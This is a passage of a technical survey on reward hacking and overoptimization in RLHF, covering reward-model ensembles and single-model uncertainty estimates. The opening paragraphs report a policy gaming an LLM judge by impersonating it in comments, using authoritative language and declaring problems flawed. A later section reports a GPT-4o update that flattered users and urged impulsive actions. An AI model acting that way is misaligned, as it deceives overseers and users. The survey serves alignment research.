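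The policy's accuracy on new problems rose to about 73% and then declined, while its reward kept increasing. The policy learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that impersonated the judge. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

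Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment, training the policy on a random 20% of the problems and keeping the other settings unchanged. The judge was a fixed general-purpose language model whose own training data didn't change, so the experiment provides no evidence about reward models trained on fewer comparisons.

With fewer problems, the policy's reward on the training problems rose faster, but its reward on new problems rose more slowly after an initial period, and its accuracy on them was worse. The appendix's title, "Smaller Datasets Reward Hack Faster", fits the results on the training problems better than those on the new ones. A comparison with a policy rewarded only for correct answers is more informative. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones grew a lot for that policy, but only a little for the policy with the judge.

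Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. Impersonating the judge, for example, requires no knowledge of the mathematics. They say in the main text that they don't yet understand the difference, and other explanations are possible. If they are right, a policy may learn an exploit from relatively few vulnerable prompts and then use it on others. Testing the policy on new prompts won't reveal the problem if the same judge scores the responses.

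In their debate method, the policy also plays a critic, which writes a critique of each solution before the judge decides. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's peak accuracy was about 2 points higher. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored verbosity.

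### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a strange rewarded habit in a deployed system. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase seemed harmless at first, but mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4.

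A second investigation traced many of them to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so there were about 78 times as many mentions per response with the personality as without it. The instructions could explain some of this, so OpenAI also looked at how training had scored responses that mentioned the creatures.

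The company compared answers to the same task generated during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The comparison kept the task fixed but not the rest of the answer, so an answer with a goblin metaphor may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to favor. Replacing only the goblin metaphor with an equally playful one would show whether the word itself raised the score.

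The habit also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. Training applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a likely feedback loop in which reinforcement learning makes the habit more common, some of the resulting answers become fine-tuning examples, and the next model learns the habit from them. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigators found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

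This is good evidence that a rewarded habit can spread, but OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that distinguishes between the possible ways it spread. The policy might have generalized directly from one set of instructions to another, or it might have picked up the habit from the reused answers. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later decline wouldn't show which change mattered more. An earlier drop, when OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, is easier to explain because users could no longer choose the instructions that produced the most goblins.

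The account also doesn't show that a reward model had overfitted. OpenAI refers only to a "reward signal" and doesn't say whether it came from a network trained on comparisons or from a language model following written criteria, nor does it give a training-set size or held-out accuracy. The reward may even have scored many individual answers correctly, since a single mention of a goblin can be charming. The problem was repetition across thousands of conversations. A reward that scores one answer at a time can't detect that, as with the repeated opening line in Raychev and colleagues' simulation.

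### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

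The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an invented example, the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the ratings-based reward scores it 2 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the ratings-based reward has 20%, the flattering answer loses by 0.4 points. If the main reward's weight drops to 60% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

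OpenAI calls this an early assessment and adds that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. It doesn't publish the weights or test each change by removing it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Standard checks before release didn't stop the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

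Those results make overfitting a less likely explanation. If the reward model had only memorized chance patterns in the ratings data, new users would have had no particular reason to like the resulting policy. Their approval suggests that the reward captured a real tendency in people's immediate reactions that conflicted with their longer-term interests. Even a reward model that predicted new thumbs-up ratings perfectly could have produced the same update.

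## Ensembles of reward models

In their split-half experiment, Bai and colleagues used a second reward model only to measure the errors of the first. An ensemble uses several reward models to train the policy. Developers train the reward models separately, score every answer with all of them and combine the scores into one reward, so a policy gains less from an answer that only one model overrates.

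### Why separately trained models disagree

If thousands of comparisons favor correct answers over wrong ones, any model that fits the data has to learn this preference, and separately trained models will score such answers similarly. Where relevant comparisons are few, many scores fit the data equally well, and which ones a model learns depends on accidents such as the random starting weights of its output layer or the order of the training data. Disagreement between models is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from too little data.

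Averaging cancels errors only if they differ from model to model. If each of n models has errors with variance s², and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the averaged error = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.5, three models reduce the variance to 67% of a single model's, four to 63%, and five to 60%. Adding more models can't reduce it below 50%.

The correlation depends on what differs between the models. Usually every model trains on the same comparisons in a different order, so a wrong label affects all of them. In the three-armed bandit, such an ensemble would be useless, because arm 3's one lucky win would make every fully trained table of scores rank it first. Leaving out comparisons at random would help. If each of five models omits a random half of the comparisons, the chance that all five include the lucky win is 1 in 32, and a model trained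 without it has no data favoring arm 3 over arm 1. However, each model would learn from less data.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning several scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and

mean − λ × variance

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. The minimum and the variance penalty are practical forms of pessimistic estimation.

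In this invented example, five models score three answers to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5. Model 5 mistakenly gives answer A a very high score because the answer is padded.

| Answer | Scores from models 1 to 5 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, padded | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | **2.0** | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B, adequate | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.5 |
| C, good | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | **1.72** |

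Each rule picks a different answer. The mean picks the padded answer because a single large error is enough to raise its average score. The minimum ignores that error, but it also rejects C because model 1 underrates it, even though three of the five models score C highest. The variance penalty picks C for any λ between about 0.05 and 1.9. But variance is in squared points, so doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the penalty. A good λ for one set of reward models may therefore be wrong for another.

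The minimum and the variance also require the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide. If one model adds 3 points to every answer to a prompt, the ranking by mean stays the same, but the minimum will almost never come from that model, and the offset will show up in the variance as disagreement. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small multiple of (r_chosen + r_rejected)² to the training loss, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

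### A simulation with noisy labels

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' simulation to open models. Their gold model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. Each ensemble had five members, trained for five epochs on the same data, that differed only in data order and the starting weights of the output layer. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

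The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules for combining rewards (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) raised the final gold score over a single reward model, by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Best-of-n never overoptimized the ensembles that used the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did overoptimize those that used the mean when the labels were noisy.

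The advantage looks smaller as a win rate. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' best-of-n answers got a higher gold score than a single model's on only about 58% of prompts, whichever rule the researchers used. The table gives the noisy-label win rates for the other two sizes.

| Parameters per reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
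|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 58% | 61% | 51% | 59% |
| 1.3 billion | 72% | 74% | 56% | 63% |

The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. Penalizing disagreement among the smallest models gave a clear benefit, but averaging their scores didn't. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score, and in a longer run of 10,000 steps the score stayed near its peak. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse.

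Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during policy training. With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the reward was their mean score, but only about 20% when the reward also included a small variance penalty. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because it shows that the policy moves toward answers the models disagree about unless the reward penalizes disagreement.

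Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth model added little. Ensembling also added to the gains from larger reward models and more data. Held-out loss predicted robustness poorly. Among five reward models that differed only in their random seed, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized in best-of-n, while some with lower losses were. The differences in loss were small, but this is still a counterexample to Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust.

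The simulation probably makes ensembles look better than they would with human labels. It reverses labels at random, whereas people often make systematic errors, such as rewarding a confident tone. The gold score also doesn't reflect errors that the gold model can't detect. In Coste and colleagues' sample answers, the policy trained with the variance penalty puts Seattle's main airport about 70 miles east of Seattle, when it is a short drive south. Its explanation of cloud computing repeats nearly the same sentence several times.

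### Models with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and asked whether it matters how the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained version five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per size and task. They could build an ensemble from five different pretrained versions or from five fine-tuning runs of the same version.

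The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant using Bai and colleagues' comparisons, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. In the news task, the reward model learned from labels on single examples instead of comparisons.

Within each size and task, the 25 models had almost the same held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point or less. But when two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't.

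Picking the best of 64 summaries gained 2.21 points over a random one when scored by the model that made the selection. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. Checking against a model with the same pretraining would therefore reveal less than half of the exaggeration that a more independent model reveals. The gap that Bai and colleagues measured in their split-half experiment may likewise understate how much the policy exploited its reward model, because both reward models started from the same pretrained model.

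The researchers evaluated ensembles with a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same preference data. The table shows how often this evaluator scored an answer selected with 3-billion-parameter reward models above one from the starting policy.

| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five fine-tuning runs | 87.3% | 80.5% |
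| Mean of five pretrained versions | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Here the mean did slightly better than more cautious rules. For the Reddit summaries, the minimum of five pretrained versions reached 88.3%. The mean's slight advantage is consistent with Coste and colleagues' findings, because best-of-64 is only about 3 nats of optimization, too little for one model's extreme errors to dominate the mean.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The next table gives the evaluator's average score for assistant policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models. The ensembles again combined their members' scores by taking the mean.

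| KL penalty coefficient | Single model | Five fine-tuning runs | Five pretrained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Weakening the penalty eventually led to overoptimization for all three, lowering the true reward. For the ensemble whose members had different pretraining, this decline began at a weaker penalty, and the true reward reached a higher peak.

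Ensembles compare less favorably with a single larger reward model. On the assistant task, the best policy trained against five averaged 220-million-parameter models scored 1.75, while the best trained against a single 770-million-parameter model scored 1.83. Five averaged 770-million-parameter models reached 2.29, and a single 3-billion-parameter model reached 2.32. In both comparisons, the ensemble had more total parameters. Some of the difference could come from bias in the evaluator, which belongs to the same model family, but the results suggest that developers who can choose a larger pretrained model may gain as much from that as from an ensemble.

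The researchers also used PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on the preference data, to judge the policies trained against the largest reward models. Its judgments also showed that ensembles helped, but they showed more overoptimization than the T5 evaluator's had. An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can evidently share their mistakes.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies differed sharply from both the starting policy and the preference data. They found five, and ensembles with different pretraining prevented none of them:

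- On the assistant task, about half of the policy's answers became lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post.
- News summaries became very short and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but also makes a summary less useful.

The central weakness of ensembles is that they can't detect an error that all their members share. If padding in the earlier example had fooled all five models into giving answer A a score of 6, the mean and minimum would both be 6 and the variance would be zero, so every rule would pick A with no sign of uncertainty.

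Small disagreements about how strongly to reward a shortcut feature hardly help. Suppose that five models score only length and give 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points per 100 tokens. For an answer of L hundred tokens, the mean is L and the variance is 0.005 × L². With λ at 0.5, the reward is

L − 0.0025 × L²

which keeps rising until L is 200, or 20,000 tokens. The minimum, 0.9 × L, never stops rising.

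Some of these errors probably came from the preference data. People slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more, and the policy greatly exaggerated both tendencies. Lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy reaches answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between two classes but are overconfident about unfamiliar ones. Changing the pretraining seed may not have made the models different enough to prevent this, since they all had the same architecture and were pretrained on text from the same corpus.

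*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result for the mean. It treats each reward model as a random draw from the models that a training procedure could produce. As the number of models n grows, the true reward of a policy trained on the ensemble's mean approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average model, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The policy therefore approaches the best available one if the average model is correct, but if the average model favors length, a larger ensemble only makes the policy's preference for length more reliable.

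The guarantee also depends on a strong KL penalty. The constant in their bound can be as large as

e^(2B/τ) / τ

where τ is the KL coefficient and B is the largest score in absolute value. For B = 3, it is about 400 when τ is 1 and about 330,000 when τ is 0.5. With the weak penalties that developers often use, the theorem therefore says little about an ensemble of practical size.

### How well disagreement predicts error

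Even on data similar to the training data, disagreement between ensemble members can be a poor guide to error. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained one model on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on part of the data, using labels sampled from those probabilities. Each member started from the same pretrained language model with a new output layer and trained on a random half of the comparisons.

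The researchers knew the true probabilities, so they could separate epistemic uncertainty from the randomness of the labels. For each comparison, they measured the variance of the members' predictions and how far the ensemble's prediction was from the true probability. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, their best result. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error.

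The hope was to use disagreement among the reward models to choose which comparisons people should label. In a separate test with real human labels, picking 4,096 comparisons this way worked no better than picking them at random.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several. Eisenstein and colleagues later did so and found that the members disagreed more, which supports this explanation, but they didn't measure whether the disagreement predicted error any better. Gleave and Irving tested only summaries from existing datasets, including news summaries that the ensemble hadn't trained on. They didn't test answers from a policy optimized against their reward models. A weak correlation between disagreement and error on existing summaries is compatible with Coste and colleagues' success, because an ensemble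 can fail to rank ordinary errors and still catch the extreme ones that a policy learns to exploit.

### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble of k models needs k times the memory of one, which is a serious problem in reinforcement learning because the policy must be in memory too. Cheaper versions share most of the network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three designs. If the main network has M parameters, an output layer has L and a low-rank adapter (the weights that LoRA adds) has A, the costs are:

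| Design | Parameters for k models |
|---|---|
| Separate models | k × (M + L) |
| Several output layers on one network | M + k × L |
| One network with several adapters and output layers | M + k × (L + A) |

An ensemble of three separate 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models has 21 billion parameters. Three output layers on one shared network, with 4,096 weights each, add only about 12,000 parameters to the original 7 billion. If each adapter adds 2% to the network, as in the reward models of *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, three adapters on one network bring the total to about 7.4 billion.

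Zhang, Chen and colleagues used three-member ensembles throughout. In best-of-n, adapters did as well as separate models, and both did better than several output layers. For PPO, separate models didn't fit in memory, and adapters did best among the designs they could run. On MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, policies trained with adapters averaged 4.35, compared with 4.20 for those trained with several output layers. Each score was uncertain by about 0.1, so this difference could be due to chance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean worked about as well as using the mean alone.

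Adapters on an ordinary language model predicted rewards poorly, so the researchers first had to train the whole network on part of the preference data. The ensemble members therefore shared this trained network, including any errors it had learned. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) addresses the lack of variety by training the adapters to differ.

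Results are mixed for the design that needs the least compute, a single network with several output layers. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three output layers on a 1.3-billion-parameter network and took the minimum of their scores. In PPO with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this prevented overoptimization about as well as three separate models did. The shared version also needed only one epoch of reward-model training instead of three. Ahmed and colleagues chose three members because they read Coste and colleagues as finding no gain from a fourth, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain.

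Output layers on a shared network may stop disagreeing as training continues. If they all use the same vector as input, fitting each one is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution unless the data can be fitted perfectly. Layers that train long enough on the same comparisons will therefore converge on the same weights, so their disagreement partly reflects unfinished training. None of them can use information that the shared vector leaves out.

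*WARM* (2024) fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained network and averages their weights to produce a single model. Models fine-tuned from a common starting point usually stay close enough for their average to work well, whereas averaging would ruin most pairs of neural networks. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. In a summarization experiment, a policy trained against it beat a policy trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. With 25% of the training labels corrupted, the averaged model also memorized fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged scores.

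One drawback is that an averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize and no minimum to take. The method also requires models that share pretraining, which rules out ensembles of separately pretrained models, the kind that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Ensembles of current reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) tested ensembles built on much newer models, namely Qwen3 language models and the Skywork-Reward-V2 models based on them, which had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. It trained ensembles of small output networks on models with up to 32 billion parameters and ensembles of adapters on models with up to 4 billion, and compared both with methods that estimate uncertainty from a single model.

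The main measure rewarded each method for confident correct predictions on RewardBench and penalized confident mistakes. A prediction counted as confident if the two answers' score ranges, each the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, didn't overlap.

No method was best in every case, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Ensembles of output networks did much better on the Skywork models than on the general-purpose ones. Adapter ensembles depended less on the starting model and did better than ensembles of output networks on the general-purpose models. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

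This fits the older finding that ensemble members can only be as good as the network they share, but it doesn't settle whether ensembles of current reward models protect a policy. *RewardUQ* deliberately studied the uncertainty estimates alone and trained no policies. Starting from a finished reward model could even make shared errors worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one Skywork-Reward-V2 model overrated invented details, and several output networks built on it may all inherit that bias.

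Combining reward models from different developers would give more variety, but Fein and colleagues' results suggest that even high-quality reward models share biases. The same problem affects ensembles that label data, such as Cohere's, because a new reward model trained on those labels will learn whatever preferences the ensemble's members share. A useful test would be to train policies against an ensemble of current reward models with different pretraining and data, and track lists, length and invented details during training.

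## Uncertainty estimates from a single reward model

A single reward model can also estimate how reliable its scores are, either by checking how closely an answer resembles the model's training data or by predicting a range of scores. Both methods use much less memory than an ensemble, but they may measure the wrong kind of uncertainty.

### Too few labels or conflicting labels

Suppose that people compare two answers ten times and split five to five. The best-fitting score gap is zero, with a standard error of

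1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of comparisons and p is the share won by one answer. Here that is 0.63, so the true gap could easily be a full point in either direction. If 1,000 comparisons split evenly, the standard error falls to 0.06. People still disagree just as much, but the gap is now known to be close to zero.

The standard error reflects epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. The disagreement that remains no matter how much data is collected is often called aleatoric uncertainty. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) models only aleatoric uncertainty.

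A policy exploits answers that the reward model scores too high. After ten comparisons, a lucky run of labels can easily inflate an answer's score. After 1,000 evenly split comparisons, the score is about right for the average person, so there is little to exploit. Penalizing disagreement among labelers would instead steer the policy away from jokes, opinions and anything else on which tastes differ. Developers might want that, but it doesn't target the reward model's errors.

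Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt has a definite value, so the uncertainty of a single score is poorly defined. For this reason, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, train a model that reads both answers and predicts the difference directly.

### A confidence width from the last layer

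Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, start with a finished reward model. The network turns each prompt and answer into a vector e, and the final layer multiplies it by weights w to give the score, w·e. They assume that the vector is a good general description of the answer, so the main uncertainty is in the weights. The confidence width of a score is

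width(e) = b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

M = λI + sum of eeᵀ over all training answers

The matrix M measures how much training data lies in each direction of the feature space. The width uses the inverse of M, so it is small in directions with a lot of data and large in the others. The constant λ keeps M invertible, I is the identity matrix, and b sets the overall level of caution.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose that 51 comparisons contain 102 answers, of which 99 have the vector (1, 0) and three have (0, 1). With λ = 1, M is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, so its inverse is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 0.25. A new answer at (1, 0) has a width of 0.1b, and one at (0, 1) has a width of 0.5b.

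Zhang and colleagues present this as a bound on the score's error, up to a constant, for an infinitely wide network. Their proof has a gap, because comparisons give information only about differences between answers, while M adds up the answers themselves. If both answers in every pair had the same first entry, the data would contain no information about that entry's weight, yet the weight would count as well established under M. The width is therefore better understood as a measure of unfamiliarity than as a proven error bar.

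### Optimizing against the worst plausible reward

The simplest way to use the width is to subtract it from each answer's score. Zhang and colleagues' method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), applies the caution to the policy as a whole. It compares the policy's average vector with the average vector of some reference answers, such as the ones people chose in the dataset. If g is the difference between these averages, the lowest gain that any plausible weights allow is

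worst-case gain = w·g − b × √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The policy maximizes this quantity minus the usual KL penalty. In the example, suppose the fitted weights are (1, 1.2), b is 2 and the reference average is (1, 0).

| Policy's average vector | g | Fitted gain | Width | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training favors the second policy because its fitted gain is higher, but AdvPO favors the first because only three training answers support the second policy's advantage.

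AdvPO averages over a policy's answers before computing its penalty, which makes it less cautious than penalizing each answer separately. Suppose half of a policy's answers have features (1, 1) and half have (1, −1). Any error in the second weight overrates one half as much as it underrates the other, so AdvPO subtracts nothing. Penalizing each answer separately against the same reference would subtract 1 point from every answer.

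Zhang and colleagues tested the width in a simulation with 13-billion-parameter gold models and 7-billion-parameter proxies and policies, using Bai and colleagues' comparisons and a dataset of Reddit summaries. They randomly reversed 30% of the proxy's training labels and trained the policy without a KL penalty. The width grew with the gap between proxy and gold reward. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked that gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five models didn't fix this. The gold reward eventually fell with PPO but stayed high with AdvPO, which also kept the policy closer to its starting point.

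This evidence is encouraging because the answers came from a policy under optimization. But the samples covered the whole training run, and both the width and the reward gap tended to rise over that time. Anything else that grows during training, such as KL divergence, could show a similar correlation with the gap. A stricter test would check whether the width identifies the overrated answers within a single training step.

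They also trained policies on real human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table shows the percentages of AdvPO's wins and losses, and the rest are ties.

| Opponent | Assistant answers (200 prompts) | Summaries (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31–20 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
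| The same width, subtracted from each answer | 36–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43–30.5 | 77–20 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

The reference answers account for much of AdvPO's success on summaries. Against PPO with the same references, its lead shrinks from 57 points to 16. That comparison best isolates the effect of uncertainty. AdvPO wins it on both datasets, but neither result alone is statistically significant at the 5% level. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage, because its members were less than half the size of AdvPO's reward model.

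### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single best set. Computing this distribution exactly is infeasible for a large network, so researchers often use the Laplace approximation. This is a normal distribution centered on the trained weights and wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss.

For the final layer alone, the result resembles Zhang and colleagues' formula. *RewardUQ* gives the uncertainty of a score as √(eᵀH⁻¹e), where

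H = λI + sum of p(1 − p) × ddᵀ over all training pairs

Here d is the difference between the two answers' vectors and p is the predicted probability of the label. Using differences avoids the gap in Zhang and colleagues' proof. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model gives even odds but only 0.01 when it is 99% confident, so memorizing a lone comparison does little to lower the estimated uncertainty. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving this factor out of its own tests to save computation, so those tests lack this protection against memorized pairs.

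Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the approximation to LoRA weights throughout a 70-million-parameter proxy. The labels came from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and best-of-n selected from up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary proxy, the gold reward fell at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the proxy's reward gave considerably better results, and the two penalties differed little.

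An ensemble also beat the single proxy, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved it further. Those penalties assume that the members' errors are independent, which is unlikely when all the members learn from the same comparisons. The penalties also don't account for disagreement between members. Yang and colleagues mention a benefit in reinforcement learning in their conclusion, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

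### Reward models that output a distribution

Another approach is to have the network output a mean and a spread for each answer. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) uses the spread to represent variation in human preferences and relies on an ensemble of such models for epistemic uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, try to capture both with one model trained on ordinary comparisons. They average the Bradley–Terry probability over all the scores that the two distributions allow:

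P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B²

In this formula, σ is the logistic function, μ is an answer's mean score and s is its spread. If the model scores the worse answer 3 points higher with no spread, the loss is 3.05. A combined spread of 3 reduces the loss to about 1.6. Training therefore widens the spread on pairs the model gets wrong and narrows it on pairs it gets right.

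However, the labels on one pair can't determine the spread, because a score gap of 1 with no spread predicts the same 73% preference as a gap of 2 with a combined spread of about 2.8. The loss also doesn't require a wide spread on unfamiliar answers, where the network has to extrapolate both the score and the spread.

Sun and colleagues' tests were nevertheless promising. The model's uncertainty rose as they reversed more of the training labels, until half were reversed, and then fell, as labeler uncertainty should. It was also higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and had GPT-4o-mini compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

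| Reward | Training steps before the peak | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five models | 896 | 47.0% |
| Minimum of five models | 896 | 50.3% |
| Distributional model with penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The penalty delayed the decline and raised the peak, but it is unclear whether caution was the reason. Sun and colleagues don't penalize the spread itself, which worked less well. They penalize the average overlap between an answer's score distribution and those of other answers, multiplied by 10. For two distributions with equal spread s, the overlap is

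e^(−(μ_A − μ_B)² / (8s²))

If all spreads are 1 and the other answers score 0, an answer that also scores 0 has an overlap of 1 and loses 10 points. An answer that scores 4 has an overlap of 0.14 and loses 1.4 points, so its lead grows from 4 points to almost 13. Unless an outlier has a much wider spread than other answers, the penalty favors the extreme scores it should restrain. Scores vary more in real training, which weakens this effect, but the formula still makes it hard to attribute the improvement to avoiding uncertain answers.

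### Calibration after the policy changes

An uncertainty estimate is well calibrated if, for example, its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. *RewardUQ* found reasonable calibration on RewardBench for the two model sizes it examined closely, with predicted preference probabilities off by less than 10 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence that the estimates would be well calibrated on answers from an optimized policy.

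*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to give its uncertainty estimates a formal guarantee. Its reward model learns from numerical ratings and predicts a range for each one. The method then adjusts the ranges until they contain 90% of the ratings in a held-out set. This coverage is guaranteed for new answers only if they are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same source. Policy training breaks this condition, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the ranges unreliable.

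They propose multiplying each answer's advantage in GRPO (how far its score is above the group average) by

signal variance / (signal variance + the answer's noise variance)

so that answers with wide ranges have less influence. In their example, a padded answer scores 20, a helpful one scores 8 and the group average is 9. The weight can shrink the padded answer's advantage almost to zero. But the formula still uses the unweighted average, so the helpful answer remains below it and training still discourages it.

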